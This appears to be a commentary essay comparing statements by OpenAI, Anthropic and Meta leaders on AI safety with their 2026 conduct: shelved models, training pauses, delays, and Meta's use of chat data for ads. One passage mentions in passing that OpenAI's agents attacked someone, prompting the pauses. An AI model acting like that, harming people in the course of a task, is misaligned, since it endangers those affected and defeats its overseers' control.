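| Act | Likely cost | What weakens it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new flagship | It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and another breach might have cost more |
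| OpenAI pauses training | Time in the race | Each pause followed a security failure |
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | The estimate of the lead is Amodei's |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Six weeks or more | Only Anthropic knows the original date |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Some secrecy | It depends on what they are free to publish |
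| Meta delays a Muse model | Time in the race | Outsiders can't check the reason |
| All three sign the White House Accord | Almost nothing | A company can ignore it without penalty |

OpenAI made the most visible sacrifice by giving up a model it had planned to sell within weeks. But a company indifferent to danger might have done the same, because a second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits and new laws. Fortune reported in July that some people had called the first attack a marketing stunt. The pauses that followed make that hard to believe, because companies rarely withdraw a product to promote it.

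Anthropic's six-week delay is more informative in one way, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would have given up half its lead. But OpenAI had also delayed training, so the two companies may have ended up about as far apart as before.

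Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, listing it as a business risk in its S-1, before Amodei presented it to the public as leadership on safety. The blogger still believes the company delayed something, because a false statement in the filing could bring legal trouble. The earlier disclosure therefore makes Amodei's announcement less newsworthy but easier to believe.

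A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought Anthropic also gave something up in its other steps, especially by moving researchers from capabilities to safety. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved and that more than 100 other employees are following. These moves would be hard to fake for long, because the employees would know and some talk to journalists. Capabilities research continues on a smaller scale, however, and will make up for part of the delay.

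People who worry about catastrophic risk wanted more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress and a deal with China, and he would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible to allow time for that deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. He is most frustrated that Amodei's essays open with AI's great potential and assert that things will go well if everyone does their job. Both slowdown essays do begin with cures for disease, so Amodei still introduces his warnings with a short version of *Machines of Loving Grace*.

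### Where essays and conduct part

OpenAI has tried to build as much computing power as possible, as Altman urged in *Abundant Intelligence*, but its use of that power fits the essay less well. Altman wrote there that nobody wants to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every child. A week later, OpenAI launched its video app, Sora. In *Sora update #1*, Altman (2025) reported that people were making far more videos than expected, many for very small audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from them. A popular app might one day pay for medical research, but that October Sora was using scarce computing power for neither cancer research nor tutoring.

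On safety, OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was more cautious than Altman's essays. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that we don't know how far beyond human intelligence we can go, "but we are about to find out". Seventeen months later he proposed a limit. The pauses fit his February 2023 advice to slow down at critical moments, but they came after OpenAI's agents had attacked someone, which a plan to solve alignment first should have prevented.

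Anthropic's conduct fits the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* better than it fits the company's cautious reputation. Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly and stay ahead, and a company with that aim would be reluctant to promise to stop. Anthropic did make some sacrifices for caution when it held back Mythos and delayed its next model. The widest gap is over self-improving AI. Amodei tells the public that it should be approached very carefully, while Anthropic told investors that it was necessary for the company's survival.

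Meta has been careful about open release, as Zuckerberg said it would be. It kept Muse Spark closed and opened Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model. His main promise was an assistant that serves each user's own goals, but Meta's conduct suggests otherwise. Two months after the letter, it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Some users may like more relevant advertisements, but advertisers pay Meta to serve the advertisers' goals.

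### Incentives instead of insincerity

The executives could have been sincere despite all of these gaps. Suppose Altman would like to slow down but believes that a rival would then take his customers and build the same system anyway. He would carry on, just as he would if he cared only about money. Outsiders therefore learn very little about his sincerity from seeing him carry on, and would learn much more if he stopped alone. Fear of rivals also explains why Amodei and Altman found it easy to agree in public, since a slowdown that binds everyone would set each company back much less than one it undertakes alone.

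Amodei described this pressure in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the trillions of dollars at stake a trap. Quartz said the essay also read as a positioning statement. It can be both, since a company that wants a reputation for caution benefits from explaining why caution is difficult.

The pressure on these companies comes more from competitors, and from commitments their executives chose to make, than from shareholders. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Mowshowitz expects a special share to let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, roughly six times the $131 billion it has on hand. It must keep growing quickly to meet those commitments, and each new contract makes delays harder to afford.

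A law would ease the pressure by slowing every American developer at once. Amodei wants one that requires a waiting period of at least 60 days, but Congress may never pass it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Until such a law passes, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days.
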